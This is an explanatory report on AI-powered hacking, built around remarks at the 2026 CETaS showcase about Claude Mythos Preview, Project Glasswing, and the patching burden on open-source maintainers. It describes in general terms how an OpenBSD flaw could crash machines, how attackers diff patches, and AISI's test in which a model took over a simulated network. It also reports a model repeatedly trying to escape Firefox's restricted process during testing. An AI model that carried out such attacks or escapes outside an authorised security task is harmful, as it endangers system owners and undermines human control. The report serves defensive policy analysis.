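# Cyber experts' optimistic view of AI hacking at the 2026 CETaS showcase

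## What was said at the 2026 CETaS showcase about Claude Mythos?

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a policy research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for artificial intelligence and data science. Its 2026 annual showcase, in London, opened with a discussion of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from general release because of its ability to hack. Alexander (Sacha) Babuta, the director of CETaS, said that companies could use such models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Ben Collier, a senior lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, presented research on online crime forums, where most members lacked the skill to commit cybercrime with AI. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced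 AI models, was more pessimistic. His staff had recently seen a model take over an entire simulated company network.

The remarks of all three come from one Computer Weekly article, *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, published in May 2026. The headline fits Babuta's and Collier's remarks but not Beaumont's.

### CETaS and the British security world

The Turing Institute launched CETaS in June 2022 to inform UK security policy through interdisciplinary research, according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). The centre's early publications covered disinformation in Russia's war in Ukraine and the use of publicly available information as intelligence. The institute also emphasises security in its London Tech Week exhibitor entry, *The Alan Turing Institute*, which lists defence and national security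 first among the fields its research serves.

CETaS works closely with government. Its staff meet partners from government and industry every quarter to discuss new technology, as Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva explain in *CETaS Outlook* (2026). In 2024 it wrote a report on AI in intelligence analysis for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The government described the centre as independent in its news story on that report, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. Babuta, who was already director, said then that AI was a critical tool for analysts but also brought new kinds of uncertainty into their work. So he had spoken publicly about the technology's drawbacks before he voiced optimism in 2026.

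### Vulnerability, zero-day, exploit and patch

Four computer security terms recur throughout the debate about Mythos, and one flaw is enough to explain them. Mythos Preview found the flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being unusually hard to break into. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, explains how the flaw worked.

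When computers exchange data over the internet, the sender numbers the bytes and the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. A sender running OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, which are the stretches the receiver has not yet confirmed. When a new report comes in, OpenBSD deletes any gap that the report fills, and adds a new gap to the end of the list if the report reveals one. The code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start.

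The omission was harmless on its own. But the numbers wrap round to zero after about four billion, so a false start about two billion away from the true position makes the comparison give the wrong result. OpenBSD then treats the stretch as starting both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far, which is impossible for a genuine number. It deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new gap to the deleted entry, and crashes.

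The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. It was in the code for 27 years without OpenBSD's developers knowing, which made it a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix yet because the software's maker does not know about it. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. In this case, it is a message containing a carefully chosen false number, which anyone who could connect to the machine could send to crash it. OpenBSD now has a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. It protects the machines whose owners install it.

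That last condition matters because much of the harm that hackers do comes through flaws that already have a patch, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Specialists call these flaws "N-days" and call the period before everyone has installed the patch the "patch gap". Publishing a patch can even help attackers, who can study what it changed to find the flaw.

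### What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities, with at least one in each of the major operating systems and browsers. To find them, Anthropic's researchers placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, gave the model a short instruction to look for a security vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and wrote a bug report with a demonstration attack. The researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of copies would not all find the same bug, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain one. A final copy read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones.

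About a thousand such runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, turned up the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The figure of "thousands" needs some care because it depends largely on the model's own ratings of how serious each flaw was. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them, and Anthropic extrapolated from that to the rest. Outsiders could check very little at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its unpublished reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document, which lets the company prove later that it already held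 that document in April.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back only partly because of the number of flaws it found. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete one. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at using them. In one experiment, it tried several hundred times to build working exploits from flaws it had found in Firefox and succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

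The model also lowered the skill needed to carry out an attack. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run their own code on someone else's machine. By morning they had a complete, working exploit.

Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking model, and Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos's hacking abilities as a by-product of general progress in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, any company that makes its models better at programming will eventually build one with similar abilities, and withholding one model can only delay this. Anthropic itself expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

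Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for using the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems and in shared open-source code. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and promised a public report within 90 days. It also planned to develop safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, testing them first on a less capable model, so that it could eventually offer models of this class widely. By October 2026 it was moving Glasswing's members into a broader programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

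Opinion on the decision divided immediately. The software developer Simon Willison supported it on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The security specialist Bruce Schneier called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier, 2026) and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. In Westminster, Vickers (2026) found in *Mythos And AI Hacking* that most informed observers thought the decision was partly necessary and partly PR. That seems sensible, because a company gains from describing its product as too powerful to sell, but the flaws Mythos found were real, and the maintainers of OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and Linux had to patch them.

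### What the three speakers said

Computer Weekly's short trade-press report on the showcase includes only a few sentences from each speaker and gives no day, or any venue beyond London. Searches turn up no programme, recording or published text of the talks. The words "optimistic" and "pessimist" are the reporter's and don't appear in any of the article's quotations. Each speaker quite possibly added qualifications that the reporter had no room for.

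#### Babuta: companies can fix their own flaws

Babuta opened the conference and described Mythos Preview as a major improvement in mathematics, software engineering, cyber security and the automated detection of vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly also reports that the model can find undiscovered flaws in real systems and exploit them without help. Babuta argued that a company could use the same ability for defence, by running such a model on its own systems to find holes quickly and patch them, and so "strengthen digital security for everyone". His optimism therefore did not depend on doubting Anthropic's account of the model.

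The phrase "for everyone" is reasonable because many companies run the same operating systems, browsers and libraries. If one company finds and reports a flaw, that can lead to a patch for all the others.

Anthropic had made much the same case in April, when it saw "reason for optimism" because a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands is also very good at finding and fixing flaws. Carlini and colleagues, who are researchers at Anthropic, were more guarded. They compared Mythos Preview with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expected the same of language models "eventually", but thought that attackers might have the advantage in the short term if AI companies released models carelessly, and that the transition could be difficult in any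 case. Babuta's remarks, as printed, do not distinguish between the short term and the long term.

They also don't address who could do what he described. In the spring of 2026, the "companies" that could were Glasswing's members. Vickers reported that the UK was still in talks with Anthropic about access for British banks and businesses, and that clients of NCC Group, a British security firm, were asking whether it could offer them something equivalent. Patching flaws also takes longer than finding them. Connor Attridge, a visiting researcher at Babuta's institute, told Vickers that he expected that lag to grow, and he was especially worried about hospitals and government departments with old software and small IT teams. None of this refutes Babuta, who said what companies can do but didn't predict how many would manage it in time.

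#### Collier: most forum criminals lack the skill

Collier spoke about the people involved in cybercrime. He and his fellow researchers had studied the cybercrime community from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. They found a number of "dark AI" products on its forums. Sellers advertise these chatbots as built for crime, or as ordinary models heavily retrained and stripped of their restrictions. The products had aroused some early enthusiasm but had made little impact since.

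Forum users were more interested in legitimate products. Many aspiring criminals were experimenting with ChatGPT and Claude and were excited by what they found. On closer inspection, the researchers found that most people in these discussions lacked the basic technical skills to use the tools effectively for crime. A program written by a model is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it works or where to run it.

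Collier added that forum members did use AI for vibe coding, which means producing software by describing it to a model and paying little attention to the code itself. They used it partly for hobby projects and partly for the everyday running of criminal businesses, since most of the programming in cybercrime is the same administration and basic engineering that any small startup needs. Many criminals therefore "don't actually need to jailbreak Claude to get real utility out of it", Collier said. Jailbreaking means getting round the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.

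The remark is partly reassuring, because it suggests that criminals were mostly using AI to save office work, not to find new ways to break into computers. But this is the kind of help that AI companies are least able to refuse. Guardrails can only stop requests that look harmful, and a request to repair a payment page or tidy up a customer database looks the same whoever sends it. Criminals who spend less time on administration may also commit more crimes, even if those crimes are no more sophisticated than before.

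Collier's findings are of limited use for judging Mythos because the study period ended more than three months before Anthropic announced the model. They describe what forum members did with earlier, weaker models. The study also covers forums, not state-sponsored hackers. Joyce Hakmeh of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, told Vickers that she was worried about groups such as Volt Typhoon gaining the ability to search for zero-days. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has targeted American power grids and pipelines, and groups like it already have the skills that Collier found forum members lacked.

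#### Beaumont: "the discomfort is appropriate"

Before joining AISI, Beaumont was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted his October 2025 appointment as a shift from safety towards security. AISI has about 100 employees and no regulatory power. However, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

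He told the showcase that a frontier model, one of the most advanced available, had carried out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. His institute estimated that a skilled human professional would need 20 hours to do the same work. No model had done it before, and some weeks later his staff tested a second one. Computer Weekly names neither model, but The Star reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had recently completed an attack matching this description, so the second was probably OpenAI's.

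Beaumont distinguished this from a chatbot giving advice about hacking: "It was a system that hacked." The distinction matters for Collier's argument in particular, because a beginner still has to carry out a chatbot's advice but may not need to understand an attack that the system carries out.

In the test, AISI staff explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack vulnerable networks and gave it network access, according to AISI's own account in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

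Beaumont also said that nobody yet fully knows how to make sure such systems act as their makers intend, or how to keep them under meaningful human control as they grow more capable. The network test is poor evidence of this problem, since the model was doing what AISI's staff had told it to do. But a system that can take over a network on request could do a great deal of damage if it ever acted without being asked. Neither Babuta nor Collier addressed the problem in the remarks that Computer Weekly printed.

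Calling Beaumont's position pessimism is a little unfair, because the article attributes no prediction of disaster to him. He called the demonstration an "honest starting point", said that "the uncertainty is real and the discomfort is appropriate", and hoped that government, industry and researchers would base their decisions on evidence of what these systems can do. When he took the job, he also spoke of the need to acknowledge uncertainty and "resist false certainty" about where AI was going, in a statement quoted in Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

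### Why all three can be right

The speakers' claims are compatible because they address different questions. Babuta spoke about what defenders can do with a model like Mythos, Collier about what one group of criminals had done with earlier models, and Beaumont about what a model can do when someone uses it to attack a network. Most forum members could make little criminal use of AI in 2025, but a model may still be able to take over a test network in May 2026, and a bank with access to that model can use it to find security flaws in its own software.

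Beaumont's example even gives Babuta some support. Carlini and colleagues observed that the improvements that make Mythos Preview better at exploiting vulnerabilities also make it better at patching them, so a strong result in an attack test also suggests how the model could help defenders. However, defenders have more work to do than attackers, who need only one flaw that still works. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch and install it on every machine that matters. If a model speeds up the finding, people still have to do much of the rest.

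The tension between Collier and Beaumont is harder to settle. Collier's reassurance depends on a lack of skill, which Mythos Preview seems able to make up for. The Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit had no formal security training, but they wrote software for a living at the company that built the model, so they were very different from the forum members who struggled with ChatGPT. Computer Weekly's report doesn't mention anyone at the showcase having evidence of what those forum members could do with a model that could do most of the work for them.

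## Can defenders use such models to fix flaws before attackers find them?

Babuta told the showcase that companies could use models like Mythos to find and patch holes in their own systems. Finding flaws has turned out to be easier than fixing them. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that many commercial products contain, but Anthropic knew of patches for only 629. Some companies that scan their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single release of its Firefox browser. The benefit to defenders therefore depends largely on who has to fix the flaws and whether the patches reach the machines that need them.

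### From suspected flaw to installed patch

After a model reports a flaw, someone has to confirm it, tell the software's maker and write a patch. Users are protected only once they install the patch.

Finding is the fast step, and the main limit is the cost of running the model.

Confirming a flaw is slower because a plausible report can still be wrong. A reviewer has to reproduce the problem, work out whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, judge how much harm would follow, and check that nobody has already fixed it. Anthropic engaged six security research firms to do most of this work for open-source software. A program can do part of it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system in which the model writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, which filters out those it can't reproduce.

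Telling the maker about a flaw takes little work. By convention, the finder does so privately and publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw. If the maker produces a patch within that time, the finder instead publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, so that users can install it first.

Writing the patch is also slow. A developer has to correct the flaw without breaking anything else, then test and release the new version. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Many of Glasswing's partners use Mythos to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But people still check the results. In Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product for businesses, a human has to approve every fix, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* explains.

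The time it takes to install a patch varies most. Phones and browsers usually update themselves. TechFinitive's *When it comes to keeping up with AI-powered updates* points out that a bad update to network equipment can cut off a whole office, so administrators weigh each patch against what is running, wait for a night or a weekend, and sometimes skip it. Old flaws therefore stay useful to attackers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Not all mitigations are created equal*, people using Mythos said it was still most likely to find known flaws with existing fixes.

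The delay is dangerous because attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. If the new code checks the length of a message before copying it, the old code probably didn't, and an overlong message may break any machine still running the old version. Models like Mythos make this work faster and cheaper, so each day between a patch's release and its installation is riskier than before.

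Software makers can at least withhold the details of a flaw when they fix it. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that a huge range of other software relies on. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), he announced a week ahead that the next version would fix a serious flaw, but withheld every detail until the release. This only delays attackers, especially in open-source software, where anyone can read the changed code.

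### What happens if only the finding speeds up?

In an invented example, a company's software contains 900 unknown flaws. Its researchers find 18 a week and its developers can fix 20 a week, so they patch most flaws soon after finding them and would get through all 900 in 50 weeks. Then the company runs a model that finds all 900 in a few days, along with 100 false reports. The developers still fix 20 a week, so even if someone else weeds out the false reports, they need 45 weeks, and the model saves the company only five.

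A better model wouldn't help much. If it found another 900 real flaws, the developers would need 90 weeks to fix both sets, and they would fix no more flaws in the first 45 weeks than without it. If the company instead assigned enough people to fix 100 flaws a week, it would clear the original list in nine weeks.

A big advantage of knowing about all the flaws at once is that developers can start with the worst. If 100 of the 900 are serious, they can fix those in five weeks. But they need to know which 100, and the models' ratings have been a poor guide. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers for the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so Claude's ratings give developers little help in deciding what to fix first.

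The backlog becomes more dangerous once attackers have a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. If attackers got one after 26 weeks, the invented company would have fixed 520 flaws and still have 380 open. After a year, it would have fixed all of the original 900. If an outside finder followed the 90-day convention and published everything on schedule, about 640 flaws would become public before the developers had reached them.

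### Mozilla's 271 fixes

Mozilla also sped up the fixing. It had started with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). After fixing those, Mozilla's engineers built their own system, which set many copies of a model to work on different files, compared the results with known bugs, and fed the new ones into Mozilla's existing process for tracking and fixing security problems. When Mythos Preview became available to them, they could swap it in.

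Firefox 150, released in April 2026, contained fixes for the 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. An attacker would usually still need several flaws to take over the computer, because Firefox runs web pages inside a restricted process.

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources that month. In 2025 it had fixed 20 to 30 a month, and at that pace the 271 from Mythos would have taken most of a year. More than 100 people contributed code, and the engineers mention long days. Babuta's argument held at Mozilla, but fixing the flaws took a lot of labour as well as a model.

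Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). The argument, reported in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, is that a program contains a finite number of defects and defenders can now find all of them. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. On this view, the model mostly added speed, and defenders who work fast enough will eventually fix every bug.

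That is plausible for old code, which gains no new flaws while nobody changes it, but Firefox changes constantly. Two weeks later, the engineers wrote that they hadn't yet found all its bugs and planned to scan new code as developers added it. If that works, they will catch many flaws before release, and users won't need to install patches for them.

Earlier design work also helped. The engineers saw the model repeatedly try to escape from the restricted process by a route that researchers had used before. It failed because Mozilla had changed the design to close off the whole route instead of fixing each bug separately. Design changes like this don't add to the patching backlog each time a better model appears.

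### What Glasswing has produced elsewhere

Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had patched, and outsiders can't check the total. But there were signs that patching had sped up. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

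More is public about what has happened in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself, publishing the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a public mailing list, reproduces part of the dashboard's first version.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
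| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the number of possible flaws grew by about 640 a week and the number of patches by about 23. That gap is very large, even allowing for the fact that some of the reports are wrong and that hundreds of projects are working in parallel rather than through a single queue.

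By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 reports, only about a sixth of what the models had found, and confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%) as real flaws. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it.

The model's severity ratings have proved less reliable than the 89% agreement in Anthropic's April sample suggested. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4% of those checked, were high or critical. The April sample was evidently too small or too favourable to support Anthropic's extrapolation.

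Some of the patches fixed serious flaws. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. wolfSSL's developers have since patched the flaw.

#### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

Critics count far fewer fixes than Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, only 15 of them since September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used the public ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German AI news site, explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, but only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

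The claim about 15 fixes in two months is misleading. Patrick Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's analyses, noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws. By that measure the increase was 208. The number of duplicates also jumped, from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as bugs that Anthropic's own models had found more than once, but VulnCheck took the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Better evidence for Garrity's worry, though on a smaller scale, is that 18 flaws in the September ledger already had a patch when Anthropic reported them.

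Anthropic has not made the figures easy to follow, and Garrity is right that its various lists don't match. Schneier made a similar complaint about the first results in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most of the reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the work were already overloaded. The 90-day window no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches in November had been for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, most of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably wrong, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of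 them unchecked at the maintainers' request. But overload must account for much of the rest.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That might be because the patches arrived in time, or because few of the flaws were much use to attackers.

### Overloaded maintainers

Mozilla could put more than 100 people to work on Firefox, but many open-source projects have only a few people maintaining the code, and a lot of them are volunteers. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

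Curl's maintainers fixed 24 vulnerabilities in an October 2026 release, six weeks after the previous release instead of the usual eight. Stenberg then prepared another 55 patches for older versions, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, recounts. Curl received about ten new vulnerability reports a day the following week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. These reports came from many people and tools, so Anthropic is responsible for only part of the workload.

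Since 26 October, the curl project has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, called this part of a "survival strategy" and said every key maintainer was overloaded. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so the change affects most of the work.

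It also means giving up the private period in which a maker can patch a flaw before attackers hear about it. This is probably sensible for minor flaws, but it carries some risk. CSO Online's *Beware the ‘son of Mythos,’ security experts warn* (2026) points out that models like Mythos make it easier to combine several medium-severity flaws into a serious attack.

False reports take up time as well. In the spring, Mythos produced five supposedly confirmed findings in curl. The maintainers checked them and found one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. In October, Anthropic launched a service that sends new reports, without human review, to open-source projects that ask for it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company's reviewers couldn't keep up and had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000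 findings. VulnCheck looked at 34 of the reports curl received through the service and found the maintainers had rejected 19, rated six as low-severity and not yet assessed the other nine. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the team worked "fiercely" to reach a first verdict on all 45.

The service shifts the work of confirming flaws to the people who must also fix them. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that many projects already have too many reports, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with serious ones. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves out the projects that most need help.

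In August, Anthropic also committed $35 million in model credits to groups that help open-source projects patch flaws and automate the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) argued that "credits are not maintainers", since a project needs people before it can use the credits. Credits might still save some labour if the models write good patches and discard their own bad reports.

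Maintainers seem much more likely to fix flaws when reports are checked carefully before they are sent. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that confirms every flaw and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. However, KIberblick is judging its own work, and a project that sends 120 reports can take more care over each than one that sends 5,000.

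Companies that own their code can avoid much of this. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, using a publicly available model weaker than Mythos. Anthropic said they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

### Devices that nobody patches

For some equipment, even an unlimited supply of developers wouldn't be enough. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan ask how easy a given system's flaws are to verify and how easy they are to patch.

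Defenders have the best prospects with phones, browsers and major internet services, which do well on both counts. Fridges, cars, electrical transformers and industrial machines are much harder to protect. Attackers may find their flaws easily, and the owners rarely update them and sometimes can't. Large cloud systems may consist of thousands of interacting programs, so a tester can struggle to tell whether a suspected flaw is real or to reproduce it.

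Schneier and Raghavan think AI will probably favour defence eventually, but they say there may be "a few years of constant hacks" first. They advise putting equipment that nobody can patch behind a restrictive firewall, a device that blocks unwanted network traffic, and giving each part of a larger system only the access it needs. Anthropic similarly recommends secure default settings, a second login check and detailed logs, which help even when a patch doesn't arrive in time.

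This is good advice, but firewalls also need updates, and administrators hesitate to touch that kind of network device. A firewall also can't protect everything. For example, wolfSSL has a patch, but the makers of devices that contain the library still have to pass it on to their customers.

### Those outside the programme

At first only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos, and Stenberg, curl's lead developer, did not. He signed a contract for access, heard nothing for weeks, and then accepted someone else's offer to run the scan, as quoted by Sethi, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

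On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Hale (2026) reported on 10 June, in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, that the telecommunications company BT had become the first British firm to join publicly.

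Even after the expansion, the programme had only about 200 members, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In August it began offering business customers a more limited form of access. They could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code and suggest patches, but couldn't give the model their own instructions. This lets many more defenders benefit without giving them a tool for writing exploits.

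Organisations outside the programme could also start with other models. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) noted in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already generally available, had comparable abilities, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

If Schneier is right, Glasswing's members had a much shorter head start than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic estimated, because attackers could use those models too. Paul Chichester of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told a London conference in June that China was thought to be only eight months behind. A large company with a security team can do a lot in that time, but a small hospital may still be choosing a supplier.

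### The national view

*AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, supports much of Babuta's optimism. Tuncdogan compares the new models with the hacking tools that became widely available in the 2000s. Attackers used those tools, but defenders also adopted them to test their own systems, and they became a normal part of security work. In Tuncdogan's view, the most dangerous period is before defenders adapt.

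When defenders find and patch an old flaw, they may also deprive an intelligence agency or criminal group of an exploit it has held for years. Tuncdogan cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that exploits for zero-days remained useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered the flaw.

However, Tuncdogan doesn't want Britain to rely entirely on foreign companies. A supplier could raise its prices, change its rules or lose permission to export its model. Government departments and defence contractors would also have to show the supplier source code and system designs that would be useful to an enemy. Britain can't afford to build rivals to all the leading systems, so Tuncdogan recommends using the best commercial models for ordinary tasks and British or open-source ones for the most sensitive work. A British-controlled platform could send each task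 to a suitable model and switch suppliers if one became unavailable.

The plan would make access more secure, but it would mean using weaker models on some of the most important code. Tuncdogan also says little about the shortage of people to write and install patches. Attridge's worry about hospitals and government departments would remain even if Britain had its own Mythos.

### When does the defender gain?

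A defender gains if it can remove the serious flaws, or block access to them, before attackers can use them. Mozilla came close to the ideal case because it controlled the code, had enough developers, and made a product that is easy to update. A bank can do the same for software it writes itself, but it depends on suppliers to fix the software it buys.

Another thousand unchecked reports could easily do a small open-source project more harm than good by burying the few that matter. Its maintainers need fewer reports, with reliable severity ratings and preferably a working patch. For a water company with old controllers, a scan is mainly useful for deciding which machines to isolate or replace.

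This suggests that Babuta's "for everyone" will come true only if much more of the effort goes into fixing flaws. In the invented company, doubling the number of developers would halve the wait, while doubling the scanning wouldn't shorten it. In the longer term, the best use of these models may be to check code before its release, so that developers can remove flaws that maintainers would otherwise have to triage and hospitals would have to patch.

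## Have cybercriminals been able to make use of AI?

Cybercriminals use AI, but up to mid-2026 members of open crime forums used it mainly for ordinary programming, spam and small-scale fraud. It had not turned many beginners into capable hackers. The fullest evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which Collier described at the showcase. CETaS was more worried in its own report of March 2025, where it drew on interviews with police and officials and described AI-enabled crime as accelerating.

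### Cybercrime as a small business

In the 1980s, a few skilled enthusiasts committed most cybercrime, using tools they had built themselves. Toolmakers later found that their customers struggled to use the tools they bought, and that running the tools for them as a service made more money. Today one group may specialise in breaking into computers and selling the access, while another rents out networks of hijacked machines. Most of the code, website templates and fraud scripts are ready-made and circulate on forums.

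Hughes and colleagues treat criminal groups as small technology start-ups. The groups' hardest problems are finding customers, keeping servers running and getting the money out without attracting the police, and programming is a fairly marginal skill. Beginners can already download working scripts, so they gain little from a chatbot that writes worse ones.

These start-ups also have no investors, and they can't easily trust their partners. They rarely invent new technology and usually adapt what already works for legitimate companies. The paper uses a model from earlier research by Ross Anderson and others. In this model, a new criminal technique has to get over barriers to entry, find a way to grow, and get past bottlenecks while defenders are weak or absent. Growth stops when too many criminals are after the same victims or machines. A tool that makes it easier to start may therefore add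 little crime if the bottleneck is laundering the proceeds.

The authors then describe two possible futures, as upper and lower limits on how much AI might change cybercrime. They call the upper one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps without supervision) do most of a criminal gang's work, and one person can buy the whole gang as a product. That would change cybercrime as much as the move to rented services did. Gangs would still need some human labour, partly because the tools would be unreliable and partly because the gangs would be fighting one another for infected machines and customers.

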